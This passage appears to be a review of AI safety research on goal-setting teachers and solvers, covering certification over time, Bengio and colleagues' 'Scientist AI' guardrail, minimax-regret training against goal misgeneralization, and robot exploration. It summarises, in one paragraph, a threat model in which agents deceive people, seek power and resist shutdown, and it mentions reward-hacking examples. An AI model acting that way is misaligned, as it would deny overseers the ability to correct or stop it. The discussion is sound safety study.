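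The experiments give more support to the claim by Sheth and colleagues that passing a safety test once isn't enough. An early test could have missed both the decline in refusals, which happened over hundreds of training steps, and AMIGo's conflict with the external task, which would appear only after the student became competent.

Their mathematical version of the claim is weaker than their verbal one. They define R_t(A) as the harm that an observer at time t expects from a product A, and say that certification fails when R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t\*) > ε for some later product A_t\*. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t. The formula therefore describes an observer who already expects the later product to be too risky, but the worrying case is an observer who wrongly expects it to be safe.

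### Agents and a non-agentic alternative

Bengio and colleagues worry most about general-purpose agents with superhuman abilities. They argue that such an agent could try to preserve itself and seek power because these help with almost any goal, and that it might deceive people to avoid being shut down. Dangerous agency, they say, needs all three ingredients of agency, which they identify as intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness.

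The solvers in the table are goal-directed, but each lacks broad intelligence or wide access to the world, and usually both. Their failure to resist being switched off is therefore not evidence about the agents Bengio and colleagues have in mind. A simulated arm that receives only the positions of blocks cannot represent being switched off, let alone prevent it. The experiments bear on a narrower part of the argument, that people often fail to specify what they want. The teacher that drew its student away from the ball and the proposer that copied its reference theorem are small examples of such failures.

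Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to agents. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and the other would estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The researchers believe the system could help design experiments without being trained to pursue goals. It could also act as a guardrail, blocking an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm exceeded a limit.

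AutoRT's filter is similar to that guardrail but cruder, and its misses show why a guardrail needs to judge well. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. But AutoRT's filter judged wording, without a scene description or a calibrated probability of harm, so its errors aren't evidence of how well the guardrail they propose would work.

Their paper also describes how a non-agentic system could become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it what to do to achieve a goal, carried out each answer and reported the results back. A setter and a solver are connected similarly. A network that only outputs coordinates does nothing by itself, but with a solver attached, its outputs determine what a robot does. People therefore have to assess the whole loop, even if one component only makes suggestions.

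### Can an adversarial teacher correct a wrong goal?

So far, setters have mostly appeared as a possible source of bad goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) instead used an adversarial teacher to make a solver pursue the right goal.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to run to the corner and so ignore cheese anywhere else, even though the reward is correct.

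Ordinary training may never correct a policy that pursues the wrong goal. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the mazes and returns range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of such mazes is no larger than the error that training tolerates, a policy can count as nearly optimal in training while fully pursuing the wrong goal in deployment.

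Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the mouse actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the maze, π is the mouse's policy, V is its expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary looks for mazes with high regret, and the mouse learns to keep its regret low in those mazes. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can always choose mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, which raises the possible loss from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return on the intended goal is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of mazes from the same space.

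Rewarding Alice for regret also removes her incentive to set traps. If no policy could get back through a locked door, the best possible return and Bob's return are both 0, so the regret is 0. However, computing regret requires knowing or estimating the best possible return.

#### Results in three small worlds

The experiments used three grid worlds. In each, a small share of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from a substitute the agent might learn instead. The last column shows the approximate share needed for training on a fixed mixture of levels to produce the intended behaviour.

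| World | Intended goal | Substitute | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with two adversaries. One stored levels with high estimated regret and replayed them. The other, ACCEL, also made random edits to stored levels. Each used either the true best return, calculated by a program that solved the level, or an estimate based on the highest return the mouse had achieved there.

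In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial version led to the intended behaviour when only 1% of levels were revealing. With the true best return, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With no revealing levels, it could still prevent the failure, but only if its edits could create them.

Estimated regret was much less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on the fixed mixture. The revealing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the mouse seldom achieved a high return there by chance. ACCEL therefore underestimated how much better the mouse could have done, and the adversary did not select those levels.

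This result complicates the case against setters, since a teacher that looks for a solver's failures can make the solver safer. It also complicates the reassuring argument, because the mouse learned the wrong goal even though people had set the right reward. However, the adversary chose mazes, not goals, and the method assumes the reward is still correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. If the designers had forgotten to penalise breaking the dish, the adversary would have had no regret to detect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the case where people are unsure of the right behaviour to future work.

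### Exploration without a setter

In the single-goal experiment by Liu and colleagues, a robot arm received one hard goal chosen by a person, with no setter and no reward, and still learned a series of skills. Putting a block in a bin took an average of 9,329 attempts before the first success, and solving a spiral maze took 11,724. Each of the four tasks had five training runs, and the agent eventually learned to succeed in every run on the three robot-arm tasks.

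Along the way, the robot did things nobody had asked for. It punched the box lid until it flipped over, pushed the block far away and knocked the peg against the box. The final strategies differed between runs. In one, the arm slid the block against a wall and flicked it into the bin, while in another it lifted the block and gently dropped it. The goal did not specify which method to use, and the difference would matter with a fragile object.

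The robot's exploration was hard to predict even though a person had set the only goal it was told to pursue, so banning self-set goals would not prevent unrequested behaviour during training.

The result depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested several other methods on the same single goal. One that proposes its own intermediate goals had some success in the spiral maze, but the others, including one with a detailed hand-written reward, almost never reached the goal. The successful algorithm evaluates an action by comparing a learned representation of the current state and action with a learned representation of a possible future state. When the researchers replaced this comparison with a single network, exploration became ineffective.

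In another experiment, an agent in a maze had a goal that was impossible to reach. The agent seemed to head towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. One hard goal is therefore a poor substitute for a goal setter when nobody knows which goals are possible.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well. In a later experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues steered such a solver away from one room. Designers might use this approach to restrict exploration when there is no setter whose proposals they could reject, though they would still have to know which room to avoid.
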